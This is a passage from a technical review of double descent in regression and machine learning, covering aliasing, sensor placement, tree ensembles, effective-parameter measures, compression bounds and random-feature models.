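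Transtrum and colleagues' most realistic data concern alloys of platinum and copper. They predicted an alloy's formation enthalpy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms, from the arrangement of its atoms. Each feature describes an interaction among a group of atoms. They used 600 of the 2,346 possible arrangements for training. When they shuffled the features and the arrangements, they got ordinary double descent, with the lowest error in the largest models.

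Materials scientists prefer to add interactions between pairs of atoms before triplets, and short-range interactions before long-range ones. In that order, the error had several peaks and valleys, which lined up with the points where new columns switched from independent to dependent. Nothing special happened at 600 parameters. The best model was small and had lower error than the best model in the shuffled order. Belkin, Hsu and Xu found the same contrast between random and prescient orderings, but with simulated targets instead of measurements of a physical quantity.

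The proposed remedy is to design the problem so that aliasing stays small. The matrix X⁺Z depends on the functions and the training points but not on the targets, so a researcher can compute it before collecting any measurements. For a model with the first 100 Legendre polynomials, well-chosen sample points made the norm of X⁺Z many orders of magnitude smaller than random points did. In the alloy problem, computing the norm revealed a group of features that would cause trouble, and moving them later in the order gave a wide range of safe model sizes. Ridge regression also suppresses the peak, but it increases the data-insufficiency term.

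This method needs a list of the functions the model omits. Alloy researchers can write one down because they can enumerate the possible arrangements up to a given size, but no such list exists for house prices. The norm also measures the worst case, while the actual harm depends on the unknown coefficients θ. The decomposition also doesn't determine when a very large model beats a small one. Transtrum and colleagues restate this as asking when data insufficiency exceeds the error at the bottom of the first descent, and leave the question open in general.

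### Reconstructing ocean temperatures from a few sensors

In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) study a problem in which engineers choose where to sample. A reduced-order model describes a large physical system with a few patterns, called modes. Engineers measure the system at a few places, estimate the strength of each mode and reconstruct the rest.

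Their data are 1,727 weekly maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 44,219 ocean locations. They computed 100 modes from 1,381 of the maps and tested the reconstructions on the remaining 346. Each map is then a separate regression with 100 unknown coefficients and one training example per sensor. In the notation used so far, p is fixed at 100 and n is the number of sensors. (Klishin and colleagues use p for the sensors.)

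They ran all 16 combinations of four choices: well-placed or random sensors, full maps or maps containing only the 100 modes, noisy or exact measurements, and a pseudo-inverse or a regularised fit. The regularised fit never produced a spike. With the pseudo-inverse, a spike required both what they call a "pathological signal", which is anything the 100 modes can't represent, whether sensor noise or finer temperature patterns, and an "amplifier", which is a set of small singular values. When the maps contained only the 100 modes and the measurements were exact, 100 sensors were enough to reconstruct them perfectly.

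Klishin and colleagues report eigenvalues, which are squared singular values. With well-placed sensors, the smallest eigenvalue was around $10^{-7}$ and appeared only near n = 100. This is a singular value of about 0.0003, which multiplies errors by roughly 3,000. The reconstruction error reached about ten times the normal variability of the data. In one random set of sensors, the 24th sensor alone introduced an eigenvalue near $10^{-8}$ and raised the error to the same level. At 100 sensors, the error in that set exceeded a hundred times the normal variability.

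The early spike and the spike at the threshold have different causes. The 24th sensor was at a location where the 100 modes barely vary, so its reading added almost no information to the fit and its noise was greatly magnified. At the threshold, when there are close to 100 well-placed sensors, each one is informative, but together they are nearly redundant. A small singular value isn't enough to cause a spike by itself. Without measurement noise, the error curve was smooth at the 24th sensor, because the finer temperature patterns were also weak there and left little residual error to magnify.

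In their theory, the mean squared error is a sum of four terms, which they match to the terms of generalised aliasing. The table also lists the corresponding parts of the regression formula.

| Source of error | Schaeffer and colleagues | Transtrum and colleagues | Klishin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual error divided by singular values | Sum over directions | Generalised aliasing | Contamination by finer patterns; sensor noise |
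| Directions the data do not cover | Bias term | Data insufficiency | Error in the 100 modes |
| Structure outside the model | Residual error in the new target | Model insufficiency | Finer patterns missing from the reconstruction |

The new input's component has no separate role in the ocean problem. The test covers the whole map, and the modes are perpendicular with equal length, so errors in every mode's coefficient count equally. The study otherwise agrees with the three factors, and it is more precise than the aliasing account, which uses norms to locate peaks. The study's formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched the measured error in all 16 cases. Computing the formula took about 3 seconds, compared with 50 minutes for the direct calculation.

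The main remedy is a form of ridge regression that penalises each mode according to how much it usually varies. The penalty's strength only needs to be roughly right. Without regularisation, engineers should avoid using equal numbers of sensors and modes, although early methods in the field did so by convention. Using either more or fewer sensors helps. With the pseudo-inverse, the error had a local minimum at about 80 well-placed sensors. The benefit of using fewer sensors is a practical version of Nakkiran's finding that discarding examples can improve a fit near the threshold.

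Using fewer sensors fails when each reconstruction feeds into the next step of a simulation. Klishin and colleagues simulated the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which describes certain waves, and at each step estimated its nonlinear part from a few grid points. Some runs diverged when the numbers of points and modes were nearly equal. With too few points, the errors compounded from step to step, so the remaining options were to regularise or to use more points than modes.

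Klishin and colleagues call the near-redundancy at n = p inevitable. That is fair for modes learned from data, where engineers can only choose among existing locations, but not for linear regression in general. The evenly sampled waves of McKelvey and of Transtrum and colleagues are counterexamples.

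## Trees, boosting and Fourier features replotted on two axes

The explanation from singular values covers models that are linear in their coefficients, but Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent for decision trees, which are not. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some value. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, where the prediction is the average target of the training examples that reach it. With enough leaves, the tree fits the training data exactly.

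### How the curves for trees and boosting arose

A single tree can't have more leaves than training examples, and on 10,000 MNIST digits it reaches an exact fit at around 2,000 leaves. To keep adding parameters past that point, Belkin and colleagues grew more full-size trees and averaged their predictions, which makes a random forest. The trees differ because the algorithm considers only a random 28 of the 784 pixels at each split. The horizontal axis counts leaves in one tree up to the exact fit, and then the number of trees, up to 20, a measure of capacity they call "hybrid". Test error fell and then rose as the single tree gained leaves, and fell again as they added trees.

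Belkin and colleagues' boosting experiment has the same structure. Boosting fits small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. They used trees with at most 10 leaves and added 85% of each tree's correction, so the model reached an exact fit quickly. Then they averaged several boosted models built with different random choices. When they added only 10% of each correction, the double descent was fainter.

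An average of exact fits is itself an exact fit, so training error stays at zero along the second stretch. Between the training points the trees disagree, and averaging cancels part of the disagreement. If each tree's prediction has variance v and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

$$v\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big).$$

With ρ = 0.2, the average of twenty trees has about a quarter of the variance of a single tree. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) concludes that the second descent in forests comes from added regularisation, and that it looks like the effect of a more complex model because capacity is defined in an odd way. *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* (2021) also questions whether exact fitting explains the fall in test error once a forest has more than one tree.

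### Varying one quantity at a time

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, tested this objection by repeating the experiments and varying one quantity at a time. With the number of trees fixed, test error was U-shaped or L-shaped (falling, then levelling off) in the number of leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, it was L-shaped in the number of trees. Boosting gave the same results, with rounds in place of leaves and averaged models in place of trees. Test error never descended twice when only one quantity varied.

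They then switched from adding leaves to adding trees earlier, at 50, 100, 200 or 500 leaves. The peak moved to the new switching point, and disappeared when the switch came early enough. Averaging more trees also lowered test error when the trees were too small to fit the training data exactly, so this second descent doesn't require an exact fit.

*Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in a genomic prediction task. The error curve was U- or L-shaped when tree size and ensemble size varied separately, and double descent reappeared when they varied one after the other along a single axis.

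I find this critique convincing for trees and boosting. The position of the peak depended on where the experimenter chose to stop adding leaves, much as the small-network curve depended on where Belkin and colleagues stopped reusing weights. The curve doesn't show what happens when one kind of model keeps growing, although the drop in error is real and averaging trees is good practice.

### Fourier features as a fixed number of components

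Fourier-feature regression is a harder case for Curth and colleagues, because its horizontal axis appears to show only the number of features. They used the cosine part of each wave with real coefficients, so the threshold for 10,000 MNIST images is 10,000 features. They argue that the minimum-norm rule changes the effect of adding a feature from that point on.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a matrix X with n rows, more than n columns and full rank. Let V hold its n right singular vectors, which are the directions in coefficient space that the training inputs span. Describe each training input by its n coordinates along those directions, which gives the square matrix B = XV, and describe a new input x by $b=V^\top x$. Since $X=BV^\top$ and $V^\top V=I$, the minimum-norm prediction is

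$$x^\top X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y \;=\; b^\top B^\top(BB^\top)^{-1}y \;=\; b^\top B^{-1}y .$$

The right-hand side is ordinary least squares with n coefficients. For the earlier example with one training input (1, 2) and target 5, the only direction is (1, 2)/√5. The training input has coordinate √5 along it, so the single coefficient is 5/√5 = √5. The new input (1, 0) has coordinate 1/√5, so the prediction is √5 × 1/√5 = 1, as before.

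Past the threshold, the model therefore fits only n numbers, however many features it has. Additional features change the directions along which it fits them. Curth and colleagues split the feature count p into the number of components used, min(n, p), and the number of excess features, max(0, p − n). In the original experiment, the first grows up to the threshold and the second grows after it.

To vary the number of components and the number of excess features separately, they fitted only the leading components, a method called principal component regression. Test error was U-shaped in the number of components when the number of excess features was fixed, and L-shaped in the number of excess features when the number of components was fixed. Switching from adding components to adding excess features at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 components moved or removed the peak. They also produced several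 peaks by alternating between the two, even though training error fell throughout. In that experiment, the last switch from components to excess features came at a total of 15,000 features, well past n.

But the moved peaks are much smaller than the original. Test error reaches about 2,000 at the original peak and stays below 1 in the curve with several peaks. The spectrum explains the difference, because at the 15,000-feature switch the model uses 10,000 components, and the 5,000 excess features have already raised the small singular values. Curth and colleagues measured this effect and found that, for a fixed number k of components, adding features substantially increased the k-th singular value, especially for large k. So they can create a modest rise and fall almost anywhere, but the very large errors still occur at p = n.

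The analogy with trees is also imperfect. An experimenter can start averaging trees at any size, but the number of components can't exceed n. To move the peak, Curth and colleagues had to replace the minimum-norm fit with one that drops components. The two-axis description helps explain why test error falls beyond the peak, but anyone who simply adds features and solves the unpenalised regression will still see error peak at 10,000 features.

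### Counting effective parameters on new inputs

Curth and colleagues next looked for a single measure of complexity to replace the raw parameter count. They treat each model as a smoother, meaning that its prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of the training targets, $\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. For m inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, they define the effective number of parameters as

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x_j)^2 .$$

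A k-nearest-neighbour model gives weight 1/k to each of k training examples. The squared weights add up to 1/k, so the effective number of parameters is n/k. On the training inputs, ordinary least squares with p below n has exactly p effective parameters. Curth and colleagues extended this definition to new inputs, whereas older definitions used only the training inputs.

A forest trained on four examples shows why that matters. Suppose a tree puts a new input in a leaf with only example 1. The weights are (1, 0, 0, 0), their squares add up to 1, and the effective number is 4. If a second tree puts the same input in a leaf with only example 2, the average of the two trees has weights (½, ½, 0, 0) and an effective number of 2. With four trees that each pick a different example, it falls to 1. At the training input of example 1, though, every fully grown tree gives all the weight to example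 1, so the effective number stays at 4 after averaging.

Regression weights can also be negative or greater than 1. A straight line through two points at x = 0 and x = 0.1 predicts −9y₁ + 10y₂ at x = 1. The squared weights add up to 181, so this model with two coefficients has 362 effective parameters at x = 1, compared with 2 at its two training inputs.

In all three experiments, the effective number of parameters on new inputs stopped increasing at the switch. Adding leaves, boosting rounds or components raised it, while adding trees, boosted models or excess features lowered it. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this effective number, the second descent folded back over the first part of the curve. The plots had separate U-shaped branches for different numbers of trees or excess features, and the branches for larger numbers were generally lower and flatter.

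The measure may also help researchers choose a model. Curth and colleagues varied tree size and learning rate in boosting and kept the models that fitted the training data almost exactly. Among these, the model with the fewest effective parameters on the test inputs, a number that can be computed without test labels, had the lowest test error. It did about as well as the best model that stopped short of an exact fit, which they identified using the test labels. They describe this evidence as anecdotal.

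### How much of the test error is in the measure

If the weights don't depend on the targets and the noise has variance σ², the variance of a prediction is σ² times the sum of its squared weights. The average variance on new inputs is therefore $\sigma^2 p_{\text{eff}}/n$. For regression, this variance is one component of the test error, so plotting test error against $p_{\text{eff}}$ plots it against a rescaled version of that component.

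The Gaussian regression from earlier makes the consequences visible. With n = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the formulas give:

| Fitted parameters | Effective parameters on new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 900 | 0.36 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 0.49 |
| 125 | 400 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.90 |

The peak at 100 fitted parameters moves to the far right of the new axis, because the effective number is infinite there. The models below the threshold lie on a straight line, and those above it lie on a U whose minimum is at 400 effective parameters. Both branches have the traditional shape, but they are different curves. The models with 50 and 200 parameters have the same effective number, but their errors are 0.04 and 0.54. The measure leaves out the bias, so a user can't tell from it which branch is better.

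Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that such measures implicitly define complexity through test error, so "by construction" double descent can never appear. This objection is slightly overstated, since the measures leave out bias, but it is right about the peak. For trees, the identity holds only approximately, because the targets determine where a tree splits and so affect the weights.

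Allerbo and Schön instead define complexity as 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. It is 0 if all the vectors are parallel and 1 if they are all perpendicular. Two inputs whose feature vectors point in nearly the same direction must get similar predictions, up to scale, so a model with many such pairs is constrained. For p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, complexity is 1 − 1/p, which increases steadily through the threshold.

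A complexity measure that always rises with the number of parameters only stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis, which cannot remove a peak. When Allerbo and Schön repeated the 2019 experiments, their measure rose with the number of Fourier features and with the number of trees, and both second descents remained. They prove that averaging trees generally raises their measure, whereas the effective number of parameters falls. The measures differ because a forest can represent more functions than a single tree, but its fitted predictions vary less from one training set to the next.

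The features of neural networks and boosting models change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the complexity over the training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduced the loss more. In a small-network experiment on CIFAR-10 where every network started from random weights, double descent appeared when they plotted error against the number of hidden units but disappeared when they plotted it against the averaged complexity, because complexity eventually fell with network size. The same happened with boosting as they increased tree depth. The averaged measure depends on the whole training run, so in these cases it depends on the fitting procedure, which is what they criticise in Curth and colleagues' work.

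### Average tree size and effective dimensionality

Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, measure a forest's complexity by the average size of its trees instead of their total size. They base this on a result in learning theory about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For an average of models, the relevant bound uses the average of their complexities, so adding trees doesn't increase it.

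As the maximum number of leaves per tree rose from 2 to 16,384, the test error of forests of 256 trees had a single descent on four of five datasets. The forests overfitted slightly on the fifth. Single trees overfitted on four of the five.

The second stretch of the 2019 forest experiment becomes a vertical line on this axis, because the average tree size stays the same while the error falls. The measure therefore removes the second descent without explaining why the error falls. Buschjäger and Morik reach a similar conclusion. On all but one of their datasets, forests had higher complexity than single trees and still predicted better. They argue that diversity among the trees matters more than complexity, provided that each tree is accurate enough.

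Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, propose a measure for neural networks. They take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and compute the effective dimensionality

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z},$$

where z is a positive constant. The formula has the same form as df₁ for ridge regression, with curvature in place of input variance, and roughly counts the directions in which the data determine the parameters. For an image-recognition network of varying width, the effective dimensionality followed the test loss closely once the training loss was near zero, although Maddox and colleagues computed it from training data alone. It doesn't predict test loss for networks that still underfit, and it can change if someone rescales the parameters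 without changing the network's predictions.

Maddox and colleagues report the same agreement for a linear model. Curth and colleagues reply that for unpenalised regression z has to go to zero, and the sum then equals min(n, p), which stays at n past the threshold. The sum can't fall at a fixed positive z either, because the Hessian for least squares is $X^\top X$ up to a constant, and adding a column to X never lowers any of the Hessian's leading eigenvalues. So the sum can fall in a linear model only if something else changes with p, such as the scale of the features or of z.

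### Compressibility as a measure of simplicity

Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses effective dimensionality in a broader argument that double descent is neither special to neural networks nor a reason to rewrite the theory of generalisation. Wilson emphasises combining a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. For example, a high-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on higher degrees, as in Trefethen's improved fit, can fit complicated data but stays close to a straight line when the data lie on one.

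A long-standing type of bound makes this precise. Suppose the trained model compresses to C bits under a coding scheme fixed in advance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{test error rate}\;\le\;\text{training error rate}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error rate at most 26 percentage points above its training error rate. At 40,000 bits, the margin is 53 points. So if a larger network has the same training error as a smaller one but compresses to fewer bits, its bound is lower.

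The bound allows a second descent but doesn't guarantee one. It applies only after training and compression, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks compress better. Wilson also presents a linear model with the same curve, but that doesn't show that the curve has the same cause in neural networks.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, use compression in another sense. A predictor that assigns probabilities can also serve as a code for data, and its cross-entropy loss is the average code length. A universal code has to work for every source in a class without knowing which one produced the data. Cheng and Spiegel bound the excess test loss of a trained model by the sum of four terms:

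- an approximation term, which is zero if the true distribution belongs to the model class;
- the batch regret, the smallest worst-case cost of not knowing the source;
- the extra cost of the particular prior that the Bayesian predictor uses;
- the worst-case gap between the single best-fitting model and that Bayesian predictor, which averages over all models in proportion to how well they explain the data.

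Batch regret never falls as the class grows, so, like the classical complexity penalty, it can't produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel attribute much of the peak to the gap between the single fit and the Bayesian average.

To test this, they trained convolutional networks of varying width on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 1/10 for each class, which gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303. Every network can represent that prediction, so the approximation term is zero. Near the threshold, ordinary training gave an average test loss of 8.659, while an approximate Bayesian average of networks of the same width gave 2.303. The ordinary networks had memorised the random labels and made confident predictions on new images, whereas the Bayesian average gave each class a probability close to 1/10.

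Averaging the probabilities of independently trained ordinary networks also lowered the peak, much as averaging does for trees, without changing the size of the individual networks. When 20% of the labels were random, averages of 32 or more networks showed no peak in classification error. When all the labels were random, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in cross-entropy but did not remove it.

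Cheng and Spiegel also repeated the two-stage forest experiment on MNIST and found a sharp peak in cross-entropy. Part of its height comes from the choice of loss. A fully grown tree usually assigns one digit a probability of 1 and the rest 0, so any such tree's mistake would make the loss infinite. They replaced zeros with 10⁻¹², which limited the loss for a confident mistake to about 27.6. Adding a second tree that predicts the correct digit lowers the loss to 0.7.

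The four-term bound doesn't predict the height of the peak. Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the batch regret or the worst-case gap for their networks, and the measured gap can be treated as a lower bound on the worst-case gap only if sampling from the Bayesian posterior is perfect. They also say that the random-label result doesn't establish that the gap dominates in other settings.

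## Random-feature models with several peaks, or a peak in another place

In plain linear regression every input has its own coefficient, so the number of parameters equals the number of inputs, and an experiment can't show which of the two determines where the peak occurs. A random-feature model separates them, because the experimenter can choose the number of inputs d, the number of random features p and the number of training examples n independently.

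### Mei and Montanari's curve

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the whole test-error curve for a random-feature model in the limit where the sample size n, the number of features p and the input dimension d grow in fixed proportions. They draw the inputs x uniformly from a sphere of radius √d. Each feature is $s(\langle\theta_k,x\rangle/\sqrt d)$, where θ_k is a random direction and s is an activation function such as ReLU. They fit the p output coefficients by ridge regression.

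The activation affects the result only through two numbers. For a standard normal variable G, let

$$\mu_1=\mathbb E[G\,s(G)],\qquad \mu_*^2=\mathbb E[s(G)^2]-\mathbb E[s(G)]^2-\mu_1^2 .$$

The first measures how much of the activation is a straight line, and the second how much is neither straight nor constant. In the limit, apart from a constant, the test error is the same as if the matrix of features were

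$$Z=\mu_1\,\frac{X\Theta^\top}{\sqrt d}+\mu_* W,$$

where the rows of Θ are the θ_k and W is pure Gaussian noise, independent of everything else.

Suppose the target has a linear part with squared coefficient length F₁², a nonlinear part with variance F_*², and label noise with variance τ². The excess error then tends to

$$F_1^2\,B+(\tau^2+F_*^2)\,V+F_*^2 ,$$

where B and V depend only on p/d, n/d, the penalty and the two activation numbers. At these sizes the model learns only the linear part of the target. The nonlinear part does the same harm as label noise, as in earlier examples where misfit replaced noise, and the model also misses it on new inputs. In simulations with 300 examples and 100 inputs, Mei and Montanari swapped label noise for nonlinear structure of equal variance, and the error curves stayed very close.

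For ReLU features, a linear target with F₁² = 1, three examples per input and a vanishing penalty, their formulas give these excess errors:

| p/n | No noise | τ² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 3.43 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.13 |
| infinite | 0.028 | 0.092 |

This is the full double-descent curve on one fixed problem, and the lowest error is at infinite width. Nothing special happens at p = d, where p/n = 1/3. Mei and Montanari prove that the bias B and the variance V both diverge at p = n and fall steadily beyond it. In linear regression with equal variances, by contrast, the bias rises past the threshold.

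They present this as the first natural model with an exact solution in which the best predictions need far more parameters than examples. However, the target here is linear, so ordinary least squares on the d inputs would have an error of zero without noise and 0.10 with it. The infinitely wide model has a higher error than least squares without noise and only a slightly lower one with it. The result therefore establishes only that it is the best random-feature model.

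A very wide model also behaves like ridge regression on the original inputs with a built-in penalty of $d\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$, because the noise matrix $W$ adds nearly the same amount to every eigenvalue. Mei and Montanari find a critical signal-to-noise ratio above which any further penalty makes this model worse. Their formula for it simplifies to $\mu_1^2/\mu_*^2$, or about 2.75 for ReLU. The ratio in the noisy column of the table is 5, so the activation already regularises the widest model too much.

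### One peak at n = d and another at n = p

d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, in *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, kept the number of features fixed and increased the number of examples. With noisy labels they found two peaks, one where n equals the number of inputs and one where n equals the number of features.

The formula for Z explains both. If the activation is a straight line, μ_* is zero and Z is a product of two matrices, with rank at most d. A model with 100 inputs and 1,000 such features has 1,000 fitted parameters, but its peak comes at 100 examples. If the activation is an absolute value, μ₁ is zero, Z is pure noise, and the peak is at n = p. With common activations, Z has both a linear part and a noise part. When p is above d, the linear part reaches its full rank at n = d and the noise part at n = p.

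At n = p, the smallest eigenvalues of the whole matrix reach zero, and without a penalty the error diverges. At n = d, only the linear part is close to singular. The noise part adds to the matrix in the linear part's weak directions, so the peak at n = d is rounded and finite. The smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix has no local minimum there, but the norm of $\Theta^\top a$ peaks, where a is the vector of fitted coefficients. This norm measures how strongly the fitted model responds to the original inputs. A researcher who tracked only the smallest singular value or the condition number would miss this peak, even though it has a spectral cause.

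The built-in penalty determines how high it gets. When p is much larger than n, label noise adds the following multiples of τ² to the error:

| Activation | n = d/2 | n = d | n = 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 |
| tanh | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| ReLU | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

tanh is almost straight near zero, so it supplies only a small penalty and leaves a clear bump. With ReLU, there is hardly any bump. d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where a more nonlinear activation weakened the peak at n = d and strengthened the one at n = p.

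Label noise and the ridge penalty also affect the two peaks differently. Without label noise, the peak at n = d disappears, but the peak at n = p remains because the model still overfits the part of its own features that can't express the target. Raising the ridge penalty from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ lowered the peak at n = p but left the one at n = d almost unchanged, because the activation already added a larger penalty there.

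They saw both peaks in trained networks too. The student networks had three layers of weights and 196 inputs, and learned from a fixed teacher network whose labels had five times as much noise as signal. The peak at n = d formed early in training and the one at n = p much later, as expected if tiny eigenvalues cause only the later peak. Weight decay again weakened mainly the peak at n = p. On CIFAR-10 images, whose inputs have very unequal variances, several peaks appeared before n reached d.

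### Sampling, initialisation and label noise

Mei and Montanari define bias by averaging over the label noise alone, so their bias includes variation from the random features and training inputs. This variation makes their bias diverge at p = n.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, averaged over all three sources of randomness. Taking them in a fixed order, they split the error into variance from label noise, from the random first layer ("initialisation") and from the sampling of the inputs, plus a remaining bias. The noise and initialisation terms diverged at p = n. The sampling variance and the bias only had a kink there, and stayed constant beyond it. They concluded that noise and initialisation produce the peak, and that extra parameters help only by reducing those two terms.

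That conclusion depends on the order in which the variance is split among its sources. Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, calculated the split in several orders for a similar model. Initialisation accounted for most of the variance when the order was label noise, initialisation, sampling, but sampling accounted for most of it when they swapped the last two.

For example, suppose a prediction equals ab, where the random first layer makes a either 1 or −1, the training sample makes b either 1 or −1, and all combinations are equally likely. The variance is 1. The average prediction is zero for any fixed first layer and for any fixed sample, so neither source contributes any variance by itself. A split that takes the sources in order assigns the entire variance to whichever source it averages over first.

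The analysis of variance, an old statistical method, avoids this by giving interactions their own terms. Write Θ for the first layer, X for the training inputs and $\hat y$ for the prediction. Then

$$V_\Theta=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\hat y\mid\Theta]\big),\qquad V_X=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\hat y\mid X]\big),$$

$$V_{\Theta X}=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\hat y\mid\Theta,X]\big)-V_\Theta-V_X .$$

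In the example, the first two terms are zero and the third is 1. Adding the label noise ε as a third source gives seven terms in all.

In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) calculated all seven variance terms for random features. Without a ridge penalty, only $V_{\Theta X}$ and $V_{\Theta X\varepsilon}$ diverge at $p = n$. The peak occurs even without label noise because $V_{\Theta X}$ doesn't depend on it, while $V_{\Theta X\varepsilon}$ explains why noise makes the peak higher. With this definition, the bias stays finite and never increases with width. Lin and Dobriban proved that the same two terms diverge in a linear model whose first layer randomly projects the inputs onto $p$ dimensions. When they tuned the ridge penalty, these interactions became small and most of the remaining variance came from $V_\Theta$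 and $V_X$.

Lin and Dobriban call the size of the interactions surprising and say they don't fully understand it. The singular vectors may explain it. Near the threshold, most of the error lies in a few directions that depend jointly on the first layer and the training inputs. Redrawing either one changes these directions, so the large errors mostly cancel in an average. Linear regression on Gaussian inputs works similarly below the threshold. Replacing X by −X reverses the sign of the noise error $X^+\varepsilon$, so for any fixed noise the average over inputs is zero, and the whole variance is an interaction between inputs and noise.

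### Averaging models with different first layers

One can train k random-feature models on the same data, each with its own random first layer Θ, and average their predictions. Averaging divides every variance term that involves Θ by k and leaves the bias, $V_X$ and $V_{X\varepsilon}$ unchanged. If the terms that involve Θ contribute 9 units of variance and $V_X$ contributes 1, averaging ten models reduces the total from 10 to 1.9.

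With no ridge penalty, the variance at the threshold is infinite. Averaging a finite number of models reduces it only by a finite factor, so the peak narrows but remains. In the limit of infinitely many models, the peak disappears. d'Ascoli and colleagues show that the error of this infinite average is constant past the threshold and equal to that of a single infinitely wide model. Averaging more models and adding more features both average over more random features, so they have nearly the same effect past the threshold. Below the threshold they differ, because an average of narrow models acts like a wide model with a larger penalty, and too large a penalty raises the error.

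They also compared averaging two models with doubling the width of one. Doubling the width moves the threshold, so at some sample sizes the wider model is at its peak test error and the average of two does better. In the setting they tested, with as many examples as inputs, averaging infinitely many models with almost no penalty gave lower test error at every width than a single model with the best penalty.

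Averaging over first layers can't remove the peak at n = d. That peak is present even in an infinitely wide model, where the draw of the first layer no longer matters, so it belongs to $V_{X\varepsilon}$. In the triple-descent experiments, it remained after averaging ten models. By Adlam and Pennington's formulas, averaging over training sets would lower it, since this divides every term that involves X or ε. However, the formulas assume that each model has an independent training set. A researcher with only one dataset has to resample or split it, and splitting reduces n for each model, which moves the threshold.

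D'Ascoli and colleagues tested how far this carries over to trained networks by training five-layer networks to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, using only the ten leading components of each image. They rescaled the output so that the weights barely moved during training, which makes a network behave like a random-feature model. The average of 20 networks had a roughly flat error curve past the threshold, as the theory predicts. They then let the weights move further, so that the networks learned their own features, which the theory doesn't cover. The error of the average now dipped near the threshold and rose for wider networks.

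### Peaks from inputs with different scales

More peaks appear when the inputs fall into groups with very different variances. Suppose a regression has 1,000 inputs, 100 with variance 1 and 900 with variance 0.0001. The formula with effective degrees of freedom gives the error added by noise, as a multiple of the noise variance: about 1.0 at 50 examples, 16 at 100, 1.2 at 200, and infinite at 1,000. At 100 examples, the matrix of high-variance inputs is square, and the low-variance inputs act as a penalty too small to remove the peak.

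A similar block structure can arise in the features of a network. In another 2020 paper, Adlam and Pennington studied a two-layer network in the regime where it is equivalent to regression on a fixed set of features, one for each weight. A network with h hidden units has about hd features from its first layer but only h from its second. According to the summary in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026), the error has the usual peak where the number of parameters is proportional to n and another where it is proportional to n², when the model has far more parameters than examples.

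Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, design the error curve directly. They keep n fixed and add independent features one at a time. Past the threshold p = n, adding a standard Gaussian feature lowers the error, while adding a feature from a suitable mixture of three narrow Gaussians, centred on −μ, 0 and μ, raises it. By choosing which kind to add at each step, they can place any number of peaks anywhere past the threshold. The covariance matrix is diagonal throughout, so the peaks depend on the distribution of each new feature, not on correlations between features.

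Chen and colleagues prove that below p = n, adding a feature never lowers the test error, whatever the distribution of the features, but can raise it by any amount. With the mixture, all n training values of a new feature fall in the middle curve, close to zero, in one training set out of 3ⁿ, or one in 59,049 for ten examples. If the curves are narrow enough, the fitted coefficient is then so large that the error on a new input with a value near μ is very large, and these rare training sets account for most of the average error. Chen and colleagues say that such complicated error curves rarely appear in practice without careful construction, and conclude that the familiar shapes reflect typical data combined with a particular fitting method.

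### Peaks below p = n

That proof assumes unpenalised regression, a target that depends only on the features already added, and noise of equal variance in every example. Without those assumptions, the error can peak and fall again while p is still below n.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob show this for data pooled from two sources. The model fits p random linear combinations of d inputs, there is no label noise, and both sources share the same true coefficients. The inputs from the second source have the same covariance matrix as those from the first, multiplied by a small number δ. Let the sources contribute n₁ and n₂ examples, with n = n₁ + n₂ below d. If all inputs within a source have equal variance and the true coefficients have length 1, then as δ goes to zero the error on the first source becomes

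$$R\,\frac{n_1}{n_1-p}\quad\text{for } p<n_1,$$

$$R\,\frac{p}{p-n_1}\cdot\frac{n_2}{n-p}\quad\text{for } n_1<p<n,$$

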